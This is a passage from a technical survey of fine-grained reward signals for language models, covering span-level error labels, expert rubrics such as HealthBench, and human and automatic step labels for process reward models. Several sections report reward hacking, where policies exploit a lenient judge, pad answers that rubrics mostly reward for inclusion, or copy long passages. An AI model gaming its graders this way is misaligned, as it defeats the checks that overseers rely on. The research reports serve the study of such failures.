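The sum runs over the error types that have a unit ending at token t, and the last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. For relevance and factual accuracy, R is +1 if the reward model detects no error and −1 if it detects one. For completeness, R is a score for the whole answer, given at the end. The weights w are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual accuracy and 0.3 for completeness.

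Suppose the question is whether water boils more quickly at high altitude, and the answer begins "It takes longer for water to boil at high altitudes." The sentence is relevant but false, so its last token receives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The next sentence is relevant and correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature higher up, so it receives 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, plus the completeness reward. An ordinary reward model would give a single number for both sentences together.

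The weights also determine how much reward the policy gets for padding. A true but irrelevant sentence with no commas receives −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, so the policy gains by adding it, at least before any effect on completeness. A sentence with two irrelevant sub-sentences receives −0.1, so the policy loses. With a relevance weight of 0.2 instead of 0.3, both sentences would receive a positive reward. The team's results are consistent with this arithmetic. When they lowered the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.3, answers became 32% longer, and at 0.2 they were 46% longer than at 0.4. The longer answers also scored higher on facts and completeness, because the model copied more from the passages. Wu and colleagues present this as a way to adapt a model to different users, but someone has to choose the weights, since the span labels don't determine them.

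### What the extra detail bought

Marking errors and giving preferences each took about 6 minutes per question and paid workers about $1.65. In those 6 minutes, a worker either marked and corrected one answer or compared four answers in all six possible pairs. Writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes in earlier work on the same questions.

The reward model for completeness picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while the one trained on overall preferences predicted the workers' choice only 57.2% of the time. This gap is weak evidence for the team's interpretation that a narrow question is less ambiguous than an overall judgement, though the interpretation may be right. Software, rather than workers, compared answers for completeness to produce the training pairs. It checked how well each answer covered the passage sentences behind a worker's corrected version,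 and a fixed rule like that is probably easier to learn than human taste.

The team then trained one policy on the three fine-grained rewards and another on overall preferences, and had workers compare the two policies' answers to 200 test questions. The workers preferred the fine-grained policy on 61 questions (30.5%), preferred the other on 49 (24.5%), and called the remaining 45% ties. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. The fine-grained policy had a clearer lead on completeness, with 39 wins against 19, and its answers had fewer marked factual errors. So the labels improved the qualities they described, but the experiment doesn't establish that people liked the answers better overall.

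A second experiment by Wu and colleagues gives better evidence that the position of a reward matters. The task was to continue web text without toxic language, and an existing classifier supplied the scores, so no new labels were needed. One policy received a single reward, the score of its finished text. Another received a reward after each sentence, equal to how much that sentence had reduced the toxicity score. Apart from a constant, the sentence rewards add up to the score of the finished text, so the two policies differed mainly in when they were rewarded. Toxicity fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards, which also produced more fluent text than the single reward did.

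### Removing one reward

The team left out each of the three rewards in turn and found that they conflict. Without the relevance reward, answers grew by 76%. The policy copied long stretches of the passages, and its completeness score nearly tripled. Without the factual reward, answers became shorter and more relevant, but the policy often replied without using the passages and made things up. When asked how much it cost to raise the wrecked cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, it answered 2 billion dollars, which the passages gave as the cost of the whole disaster, including compensation for victims and scrapping the ship. Without the completeness reward, answers stayed accurate but left out useful background.

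Relevance and completeness conflict much as precision and recall do in a search engine. Adding text can only improve completeness, but it usually risks reducing relevance. The policy trained on overall preferences made fewer factual errors than the starting model but more relevance and repetition errors.

### Rewriting one marked span at a time

Models have since become good enough to make the corrections themselves. In a December 2025 project, annotators read two answers to a query and highlighted anything they liked or disliked. For each span, they ticked reasons from a list, such as "It states a useful fact" or "It's too wordy". They could mark the same words as both liked and disliked, for example if the content was good but the style was poor. The queries asked for interpretation or advice based on a document, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote the answers.

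The same model then rewrote the disliked spans one at a time, using the reasons as instructions and leaving the rest of the answer largely unchanged. An answer with three disliked spans produces three successively improved versions. Each version is paired with the one before it for training, and the later one is labeled as preferred. This produced 1,303 pairs from 277 answers, an average of 4.7 per answer. Because the procedure determines which version is preferred, the reliability of the label depends on whether the model actually fixed the complaint.

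Marking spans took 455 seconds per pair of answers, against 419 for an ordinary comparison, which is 9% longer. The ordinary comparison gives one training pair. If both answers give rise to 4.7 pairs, span marking costs about 48 seconds per pair. Those pairs overlap heavily, though, because most of the text in each is the same on both sides, and so one of them teaches the policy less than a comparison of two independent answers might. (Pairs this similar can also cause DPO to lower the probability of the preferred answer along with the other one.)

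The researchers rated the trained policies with Elo scores, the system used in chess to turn wins and losses into ratings on a single scale. The policy trained on the chains of small rewrites scored 1634, and the one trained on ordinary comparisons scored 1465. On the usual Elo scale, that lead corresponds to winning about 73% of direct contests.

Most of the gain doesn't depend on the chain. A policy trained only on each original answer and its fully rewritten version scored 1612. The remaining 22 points correspond to a 53% win rate and aren't statistically significant. The evidence therefore supports asking people which parts they dislike and having a model repair them, but gives little reason to keep the intermediate versions. The researchers also found signs that marking a single span per answer can work well, so annotators might not need to mark everything.

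In RLHF-V, a method for models that describe images, human annotators correct the segments of a description that don't match the picture, such as a mention of an object that isn't there. The original and corrected descriptions form a training pair. The changed segments show where the errors were, so annotators don't have to mark them separately.

### Disagreement or omission?

In the project where annotators marked spans they liked and disliked, they agreed moderately about which of two answers was better (kappa of 0.47), but their agreement on exact spans was negligible. The researchers attribute this more to omissions than to disagreement. One annotator might mark a vague sentence and another a repeated one, but each might accept the other's complaint if asked.

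The instructions make this plausible, since they didn't specify how many spans to mark. If an answer has ten flaws that both annotators would recognise, and each marks three at random, they will have fewer than one mark in common on average, even though they agree about all ten. The results of Wu and colleagues also suggest this, because agreement was much better when the question was whether a given sentence contained an error.

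However, nobody has tested this explanation. Two people with different tastes would also mark different spans, so the overlap alone can't show which explanation is right. The Wu scheme doesn't settle the question either, because its categories are defined more strictly than "liked" and "disliked". A direct test would be to show each annotator the other's marks and ask them to judge each one.

How developers should use the labels depends on whether annotators mainly miss flaws or really disagree about them. If they mainly miss flaws, pooling several people's marks makes sense, and unmarked text may well contain flaws. A reward model like that of Wu and colleagues would then learn from false examples of acceptable text, because it treats every unmarked sub-sentence as free of error. Training on rewrites avoids much of this problem because an overlooked flaw remains in both the original and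 the rewrite. If annotators really disagree, pooling their marks would mix incompatible tastes, and some of the rewrites would make the answer worse for other readers.

### Rubrics written by experts

Annotators can also judge one quality at a time without pointing to a place in the text. Experts often do this with a rubric, a list of criteria for judging an answer. HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, has a separate rubric for each of 5,000 health conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar Chinese benchmark of clinical questions, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), the physicians worked in 60 countries, and HealthBench covers seven themes and five axes of evaluation.

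A marked span applies only to the answer it appears in, but once a physician has written a criterion, a model judge can check any number of answers against it. In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer met each criterion. Because the expert writes the rubric for a question, the same rubric can also supply rewards for answers generated later.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, print a rubric in the same style, although a model wrote it. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units (milliequivalents), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric awards the following points:

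- 5 for applying the formula
- 5 for recommending about 150 units
- 4 for explaining why the first dose is only partial
- 3 for showing the calculation before adjusting the dose for safety
- 3 for using the patient's own measurements
- 2 for interpreting the base deficit, a blood measurement
- −1 for giving the full amount without mentioning the risk

### From criteria to one score

An answer might apply the formula and use the patient's measurements correctly, but tell the reader to give all 780 units. It would meet two criteria, worth 5 and 3 points, and trigger the penalty. Its score depends on the rule for combining the criteria. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric-based reward models, describes several such rules.

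| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Add signed points, then divide by the points available | (5 + 3 − 1) / 22 | 0.32 |
| Give credit for each fault avoided | (5 + 3 + 0) / 23 | 0.35 |
| Give a reward only if the answer meets every criterion | Five criteria failed | 0 |
| Let an essential criterion act as a veto | Safe dose not given | 0 |
| Have a judge read the rubric and give one rating | None | Depends on the judge |

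HealthBench adds positive and negative points, so an answer can offset a dangerous recommendation by doing well elsewhere. *ClinConsensus* instead gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. Meeting a few easy criteria therefore earns nothing, but an answer that meets many can still get credit even if it includes a dangerous recommendation. Only a rule that rejects every answer with a dangerous recommendation, or one that requires all criteria to be met, prevents this.

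All-or-nothing rules make training harder when nearly every answer scores zero, because the policy gets no signal about which answers came closest. Partial credit solves this, but somebody has to decide how much each quality counts, such as how much weight to give a good explanation relative to a safe dose.

Gunjal and colleagues got the best results by having a judge read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10. Policies trained on these ratings did better overall than those trained on a fixed weighted sum, but a single rating hides how the judge weighed the criteria against each other. The importance labels on the criteria may not matter much. In one comparison, a policy trained without them scored 38.8% on HealthBench questions, against 37.2% with them.

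Weights can also come from ordinary comparisons. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, had a language model score each answer on 13 features, such as factual accuracy, readability and being too long. They then fitted one weight per feature to predict which answer people had chosen:

P(A over B) = σ( Σ λ × (feature score of A − feature score of B) )

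This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of named qualities in place of the reward. In one example, two answers about the *Mona Lisa* had the same score for detail, but one named the wrong artist and century. That answer scored 1.41 lower on factual accuracy and 1.05 lower on helpfulness. The fitted weights for those features were 0.187 and 0.246, so together they added 0.52 to the difference between the weighted sums. That difference alone would give the correct answer a 63% chance of being preferred.

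The method needs little data because it has so few weights to fit. Models trained on separate samples gave consistent scores with about 500 comparisons, whereas ordinary reward models of the same kind still disagreed. On one dataset, the answer the method picked from 16 candidates beat a random answer 74% of the time, compared with 59% for an ordinary reward model built on the same network. On another dataset the figures were 58% and 56%, a difference within the margin of error. A language model judged which answers won, so these results don't show what people would have preferred. One of the 13 features is "helpfulness", which is close to the overall judgment that the method is supposed to split into separate qualities.

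### How far physicians agree on a criterion

Physicians often disagree on HealthBench's yes-or-no questions, even when a question covers a single quality. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 34 widely used criteria. In 22.5% of cases, the physicians who judged the same answer on the same criterion disagreed. Since 77% of judgements were "met", two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so kappa is roughly 0.38.

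Differences in how strict physicians are explain only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explain 15.8%. The choice of criterion, including its wording, explains only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. Most of the variation comes from the particular case. Physicians agree about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagree about those in between.

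The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked information or had ambiguous wording. Disagreement was no more common than usual when the medical question itself had no settled answer. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that benchmark designers could reduce disagreement by filling gaps in the scenarios. The gain would be modest, because missing information and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation.

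Physicians' disagreement also limits how closely a model judge can be expected to match them. GPT-4.1 scores 0.709 against the physicians' labels on macro F1, a standard measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on a pipeline for building medical models, reports 0.672 for physicians against one another and 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, an open model. Judges that agree with physicians about equally well can still differ in how high they score answers. Gemma-4-31B gave one model's answers a HealthBench score 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had reported with GPT-4.1 as judge, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's score was 16.3 points higher than OpenAI's. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only when the same judge has graded all of them.

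### When the rubric becomes the reward

HealthBench began as a test, but researchers soon used its rubrics for training. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 3,500 of its conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. They compared the physicians' rubrics with model-generated rubrics and with simple ratings from 1 to 10.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
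| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| One rating per answer | 23.9% |
| One rating, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the improvement comes from the reference answer, which raised the score of simple ratings by 7.8 points. The physicians' rubrics added another 3.1. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer beat the reference-based ratings by only 0.3 points, though the paper describes the gap as significant. Expert knowledge evidently helps, but experts may be able to supply it by writing a good answer instead of a list of criteria.

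The test also favours training on rubrics, because its scores come from rubrics of the same kind. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a similar design, with 4,000 HealthBench conversations for training and the other 1,000 for testing. A higher score means the policy has learned to satisfy physicians' criteria on new questions, but it doesn't measure whether the answers are better in ways the criteria don't mention.

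*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with prompt-specific rubrics and had three stronger models check the results. One problem was a lenient judge. When GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Gunjal and colleagues had used, supplied the rewards, the policy appeared to meet more and more criteria as training went on. Early in medical training, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit, and by the end they rejected 65%.

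Many of these errors involved criteria with several parts. The bicarbonate rubric has one such criterion, which requires showing the calculation *before* adjusting the dose for safety. A careless judge would give the full-dose answer 3 points for its arithmetic, raising its score from 0.32 to 0.45. With a more accurate judge, the share of wrongly credited criteria in medicine stayed between 15% and 21% and didn't grow.

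A more accurate judge didn't solve the other problem, which was in the rubrics. The three strong models compared medical answers from the policy trained with that judge to answers from the starting model. They preferred the new policy on 85.8% of prompts when they saw the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. The new answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. These verdicts don't prove that people would agree, since the models may favor shorter answers.

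Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is an imbalance in their rubrics, where about 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. In HealthBench's physician-written rubrics the figures were 76% and 22.5%. An expert can list what a good answer should mention, but can hardly foresee every way an answer might be misleading or bloated. The policy therefore earns more reward by adding content, much like the policy Wu and colleagues trained without a relevance reward. Penalising length directly is a partial remedy. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, adjusts its grades for response length before averaging them. This discourages padding, but a short false statement still goes unpenalised unless a criterion covers it.

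## Step labels made by machines, and how they combine with human ones

The experts who labelled olympiad solutions for Hard2Verify spent about 16 minutes on each step. Training a process reward model can take hundreds of thousands of step labels, so researchers have looked for ways to produce them by machine. One way is to have a model finish the solution many times from each step, then check the answers. Other ways are to prompt a model to judge the steps, run a formal proof checker on them, or infer step labels from data that has none. None of these methods captures quite the same information as a human annotator's labels, and the differences affect what each kind of label is good for.

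### Labels from sampled continuations

Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, made rollout labels popular. It cuts a solution off after a given step and has a language model, the completer, finish it several times. A program then compares each final answer with the known one, so nobody has to read the steps. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, write the estimate for step t as

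c(t) = continuations from step t that reach the right answer / all continuations from step t

If 3 of 8 continuations succeed, c is 0.375, and a soft label keeps that number. A hard label is "correct" if at least one continuation succeeds, on the reasoning that a solution should not reach the right answer once it contains a mistake. Math-Shepherd used hard labels, while MiPS, a similar method, used soft ones.

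The ticket answer shows how this reasoning can fail. Suppose the completer gets the following results:

| Solution so far ends with | Continuations reaching 23 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: 3 × 12 = 36 | 8 of 8 | 1 | Correct |
| Step 2: 25% of 36 is 9 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | Correct |
| Step 3: 36 + 9 = 45 | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | Correct |
| Step 4: 50 − 45 = 5 | 0 of 8 | 0 | Incorrect |

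After step 3, three continuations contain "50 − 27 = 23" instead of using the 45. This corrects the mistake without pointing it out, so step 3 gets the hard label "correct". Step 4 then appears to be the first error, although its subtraction is right.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, attribute the problem to confusing two quantities. A process reward model should estimate whether a step is correct, but a rollout label estimates how likely a particular completer is to succeed from that point, known in reinforcement learning as a value. The two often agree, but a strong completer can succeed after a bad step, and a weak one can fail after a good step.

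Sampling more continuations reduces the number of sound steps labeled incorrect but increases the number of bad steps labeled correct. If the completer repairs a mistake in 5% of its continuations, a bad step gets the hard label "correct" 34% of the time with 8 continuations and 56% with 16. If the completer succeeds in only 10% of continuations after a sound step, that step gets the hard label "incorrect" 43% of the time with 8 continuations and 19% with 16.

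Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, varied the share of continuations that had to succeed for a step to count as correct, from 1/8 to 7/8, on 3 million examples. Results got worse as the threshold rose, and the best rule was to call a step wrong only if every continuation failed.

### Finding the first error with fewer checks

Checking each step of a 16-step solution with 8 continuations takes 128 continuations. Luo and colleagues, at Google, reduced this with a method called OmegaPRM, which looks for the first error by binary search. Suppose the error is at step 11:

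1. Some continuations from step 8 succeed, so the error must come later.
2. All continuations from step 12 fail, so the error is in steps 9 to 12.
3. Some continuations from step 10 succeed, leaving steps 11 and 12.
4. All continuations from step 11 fail, so step 11 is the first error.

These four checks use 32 continuations. In general, M steps with k continuations per check require about k × log2(M) continuations instead of k × M.

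The search relies on every check giving the right verdict. If a continuation from step 12 silently repaired an earlier error, the search would move on to steps 13 to 16 and never return to the half containing the error. Checking every step takes more computation but can expose wrong verdicts, for example when all continuations from one step fail but some from the next succeed.

OmegaPRM also reuses its continuations. Each one completes a solution, so if the answer is wrong, that solution can be the next one searched. The method favours wrong answers that start from a point where the model usually succeeds, much as Lightman and colleagues sent their labellers convincing wrong answers. It also favours shorter continuations and starting points it has seldom visited. Luo and colleagues collected over 1.5 million step labels this way. With the resulting PRM, Gemini Pro's accuracy on 500 MATH problems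 rose from 51% to 69.4%, though some of that gain came from voting among many answers, weighted by the PRM's scores.

### Errors placed too early or too late

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often rollout labels put the first error in the wrong place. The team used ProcessBench, a benchmark of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step or recorded that there is none. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, in order of increasing difficulty. The team used four small open models as completers. They also had each model attempt every question 16 times from scratch, and called its success rate "self-confidence".

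Labels that put the error too early were concentrated on questions the completer seldom solved, because it failed even from correct steps, which made those steps look wrong. When the completer was a strong mathematics model, labels that put the error too late were mostly on questions it usually solved, because it could repair the first mistake and failed only when more mistakes had accumulated. On these questions the label was usually close to the true error.

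To allow for both problems, Ding and colleagues avoided questions on which the completer had low self-confidence and changed the labels of the two steps just before the apparent error. Instead of giving these steps full credit, they divided each one's soft label by the completer's self-confidence and capped the result at 1. In the ticket example, the apparent error is step 4. If the completer solves the problem from scratch 7 times in 8, step 2 gets 0.875 / 0.875 = 1 and step 3 gets 0.375 / 0.875 = 0.43, so step 3 no longer counts as fully correct.

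A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 197,000 such examples had an average F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench, where F1 combines accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions. The same base model trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5. The headline gain of 39.2 points in *SCAN* is over the base model prompted as a judge, which scored 19.9, not over a model trained on ordinary rollout labels.

The lead over human labels also comes from the easier problems. The rollout-trained model was ahead by 12.7 points on GSM8K and 2.7 on MATH, level on Omni-MATH, and 4.8 points behind on OlympiadBench. It accepted only 48% of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions, against 87% for the model trained on human labels. One would expect this if some labels still reflected the completer's own failures.

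### Reading probabilities instead of sampling

If the right answer is known, a program can measure how a step changes the model's probability of giving it, without generating any continuations. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, compare this change with the change for wrong answers:

score of step s = log(p(right answer | question, s) / p(right answer | question)) − average of log(p(wrong answer | question, s) / p(wrong answer | question))

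The average covers four wrong answers, usually generated by the model itself. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only one wrong answer to the ticket problem, 5. Suppose that, given only the question, the model assigns a probability of 0.40 to 23 and 0.05 to 5, and that adding step 3 changes these to 0.10 and 0.30. The score is log(0.10/0.40) − log(0.30/0.05), or about −3.2, so step 3 counts as bad.

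This method, CPMI, took 84% less time than rollouts and generated 98% fewer tokens. The two methods separated correct from incorrect steps about equally well, with an AUC of 0.765 for CPMI and 0.759 for rollouts (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). CPMI did much better on PRMBench, a test of particular kinds of reasoning fault, scoring 58.8 to the rollouts' 38.8.

CPMI scores are noisy at the start of a solution, when the model is still far from an answer. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried using rollouts for the first step and CPMI for the rest, which still took 70% less time than using rollouts for every step. Another limitation, which rollouts share, is that CPMI measures progress towards the answer. A correct restatement of the question barely changes any of the probabilities, so it scores close to zero.

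### Model judges

A model judge reads the step itself, so it can in principle reject step 3 of the ticket answer whatever happens afterwards. It also works where there is no single route to an answer. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) used a judge for questions that require several Wikipedia searches. Without a reference solution, QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, read the question and the steps so far, wrote a reason and labelled the latest step correct or incorrect. It had to check whether the retrieved documents supported each claim, so it could label steps incorrect even when the model reached the right answer by luck from the wrong document. Kim and colleagues kept the labels on steps after the first error, because later steps can still be correct if the model follows a failed search with a better query.

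Where a reference solution exists, the judge can compare each step with it. *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) had a model match each step to the relevant parts of the question and reference solution, explain the match and then label the step. For the ticket problem, the judge would match "36 + 9 = 45" to "36 − 9 = 27" and find the wrong operation. The judge must also allow for other valid routes. The single step "0.75 × 36 = 27" corresponds to two steps of the reference, and about a fifth of the steps the team checked needed this more complicated kind of match.

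The judge labelled all the steps of a solution in one pass, using an average of 4,591 tokens, compared with 10,569 for rollouts. On 56 MATH solutions that people had labelled, the judge's labels were 76.2% accurate and rollout labels 76.4%. On 30 GSM8K solutions, both were a little over 87% accurate.

The judge and the rollouts had similar totals but made opposite kinds of mistake. The judge was lenient. It accepted more than 80% of the correct steps, and more than 80% of its rejections were right, but it also accepted too many incorrect steps. The rollouts were strict, catching more than 80% of incorrect steps but also rejecting many correct ones. The most doubtful labels are therefore on steps that the judge accepts and the rollouts reject. Rizvi and colleagues suggest combining the two sources for this reason, though they didn't test a combination.

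A PRM trained on a lenient judge's labels can become lenient too. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on these labels accepted 84% to 89% of error-free solutions on the three harder parts of ProcessBench, but found the first error in only 11% to 16% of flawed ones.

### Formal proof checkers

Rollouts need a final answer to check, and a proof doesn't have one. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, October 2026) took its labels from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs. Two Claude models wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, with a line of Lean code beside each sentence, and Lean checked the code. Every sentence before the first failing line got the label "correct", and the sentence beside that line and all later ones got "incorrect". The models never received Lean's output while writing, so their mistakes came from real attempts to prove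 the theorem.

Lean checks the code, but the label is attached to the sentence the code was translated from, so a sound sentence gets the wrong label if the model translates it badly. A second model call therefore read Lean's error messages, tried once to fix any syntax error, and classified each remaining failure as an error in the mathematics or in the translation.

The team had Claude Opus 5 audit the results without seeing the labels. It disputed 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. In a second audit, of individual failing steps, it judged 77% to 93% of those in the translation categories sound, so the team removed all proofs whose first failure was in one of these categories. It also judged 13 of 30 steps sound in the two largest categories of mathematical fault. A "correct" label from this process therefore seems very reliable, but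 an "incorrect" label seems much less so, even after the removal.

The final set has 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 step labels and no human annotation. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on these labels and another on PRM800K, with the same method and number of updates. The model trained on Lean's labels did better on Hard2Verify (72.8 against 63.1) but worse on ProcessBench (74.9 against 83.0). It also picked a correct proof from 16 candidates 35.9% of the time, against 33.2% for the other model and 32.4% for random choice.

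Each model did better on the kind of text it was trained on. PRM800K, like ProcessBench, contains short solutions. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the gains on proofs came from Lean's labels or simply from training on proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge this and say they haven't trained a model on the same proofs with labels from a model judge.

### Training without step labels

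Two methods from 2026 train a PRM from solutions that carry no step labels. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, published in May, do without the final answers as well. They insert a plus sign after each step before a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error itself, then read off the probability that a language model gives to each sign. The score for a first error at step j is

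S(j) = log p(minus after step j) + sum over earlier steps t of log p(plus after step t)

Suppose the model gives the plus sign probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.70 after the four steps of the ticket answer. The probability that step 3 is the first error is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.34. The probability of no error is slightly higher, at 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.36, so the mistake goes undetected.

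This method is a kind of model judge when it scores one solution at a time. Gadetsky and colleagues improved on it by putting several marked solutions into one prompt, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. They then trained a PRM to choose error positions that make the joint score high. The joint score needed a correction because it could become very high if every solution was marked as having its error at the same step, regardless of where the real errors were.

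The trained PRM beat the one-at-a-time judge on all four parts of ProcessBench, with an average F1 of about 48 against 37. It was trained on the solutions in PRM800K with the labels removed. Humans still had some influence on the training data, because Lightman and colleagues had chosen most of those solutions for their convincing mistakes.

Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *SPRM*, a November paper, use the final answers but no rollouts or judges. They first train a small network, v, to predict from numerical representations of the question and steps whether the final answer is right. They then divide its prediction among the steps with a method from cooperative game theory, which shares a group's payoff among its members according to what each contributed. Write X for the representations of the whole solution, x(t) for that of step t, b for an empty input and B for a solution made up entirely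 of empty inputs. Then

credit of step t = (x(t) − b) · ∫₀¹ [gradient of v with respect to x(t), at B + α(X − B)] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the solution changes gradually from blank to complete, and each step's credit is the part of the change in v that comes from that step's representation. The credits add up to the total change, so if v predicts a 50% chance of success for the blank solution and 10% for the ticket answer, they must sum to −0.40. They might be +0.05 for the question and first two steps together, −0.35 for step 3 and −0.10 for step 4.

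Bao and colleagues use only the sign of each credit, and only if a second test gives the same sign. This test blanks out the step and measures how the prediction changes. They also look up similar steps in other solutions. If steps like "36 + 9 = 45" occur mostly in solutions that fail, that counts against step 3.

The resulting PRM scored 60.0 on ProcessBench. A PRM with the same base model scored 35.5 when trained by labeling every step with its solution's final verdict. This is the most informative comparison because most of the other PRMs in the paper have different base models. Sharing out the credit brought the score to 50.2, the sign test raised it to 55.4, and the comparison with similar steps raised it to 60.0. Using random steps instead of similar ones eliminated that last gain.

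The method also carried over to programming. A PRM trained on code picked a working program from 32 candidates for 52.1% of problems, compared with 48.6% for the version that labeled every step with the final verdict. The difference is about five of the 134 problems.

### Rollouts, a judge and people compared

Zhang and colleagues compared the three main label sources. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on each source, then tested each model on ProcessBench and by best-of-8 selection, averaging accuracy over seven problem sets.

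| Label source | Examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, public Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, same solutions as the Qwen team's rollouts | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, with less than a third as many training examples as the PRMs trained on the judge's labels or the Qwen team's rollouts. On best-of-8, it came last of those three. None of the four PRMs beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.

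The judge and the Qwen team's rollouts labelled the same solutions, so the 6.4-point gap between them is the only one in the table that measures label quality alone. PRM800K contains different solutions, many of them chosen for their convincing mistakes, so the 10-point lead of human labels over the judge reflects both the labels and the better choice of solutions. The comparison doesn't include human labels for the Qwen team's solutions or judge labels for PRM800K's.

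The breakdown by difficulty fits the strict and lenient patterns in *SPARE*. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on rollout labels scored 13 points higher than the one trained on the judge's labels. On OlympiadBench it scored 19.4, against 39.4 for the judge-trained PRM, and accepted only 41% of flawless solutions. The completers presumably failed on many hard problems even from correct steps, which trained the PRM to reject them. The judge-trained PRM accepted 97% of flawless OlympiadBench solutions but found only 25% of first errors. The PRM trained on human labels did better overall than either, accepting 87% of flawless solutions and finding 36% of first errors, although its labels covered only MATH problems.

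### Why choosing right answers is a poor test

Best-of-8 and ProcessBench rank the label sources in nearly opposite orders because best-of-8 scores only the final answer. Suppose one candidate for the ticket problem reads "36 + 9 = 27, so the change is 50 − 27 = 23". The sum is false but the final answer is correct, so best-of-8 gives credit to a PRM that picks this candidate. A PRM that correctly rejects the candidate for its false sum may pick one with a wrong final answer instead and get no credit.

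Such candidates aren't rare. Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions that reached the right answer, written by the same model as the eight candidates. A substantial share contained reasoning errors, and the share was larger for harder problems. ProcessBench has 521 solutions with right answers but faulty reasoning. On average across its four parts, the PRM trained on human labels found the error in 38% of them, while the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data found it in 4%.

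Best-of-8 is a poor measure of step checking, and the clearest example is an outcome reward model. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, which gives one score to a whole solution, reached 68.9% on best-of-8, while the Qwen team's final PRM of the same size reached 69.3%. On ProcessBench, they scored 38.9 and 78.3 respectively. Gadetsky and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 with their own best-of-8 test. Ten PRMs all averaged between 60.0% and 60.8%, including models whose ProcessBench scores range from under 30 to over 70.

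A developer who tunes a PRM on best-of-N may therefore end up with something close to an ORM. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by recording which step of each solution scored lowest. In four published PRMs, the lowest-scoring step was the last one, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. The product and the minimum of the step scores both depend heavily on the lowest score, so for these models the choice between candidates often depended mainly on the final answer.

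Rollout-trained PRMs also need a different rule for combining step scores. Suppose a model solves a hard problem correctly, and a rollout-trained PRM scores its four steps at 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. No step is wrong, but the early scores are low because much of the problem was still unsolved. The product of the four scores is 0.135 and the minimum is 0.3, both low for a correct solution. The last score estimates the chance that the whole solution is right, so it is the natural one to use. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product and the minimum worked better for those trained on labels from people or a judge.

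### Keeping the labels on which two sources agree

Zhang and colleagues then combined their two automatic sources by consensus filtering. They kept a solution only if the rollout labels and the judge's labels marked the same step as the first error, or both marked no error. About 40% of the 860,000 examples remained. A PRM trained on this smaller set was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels.

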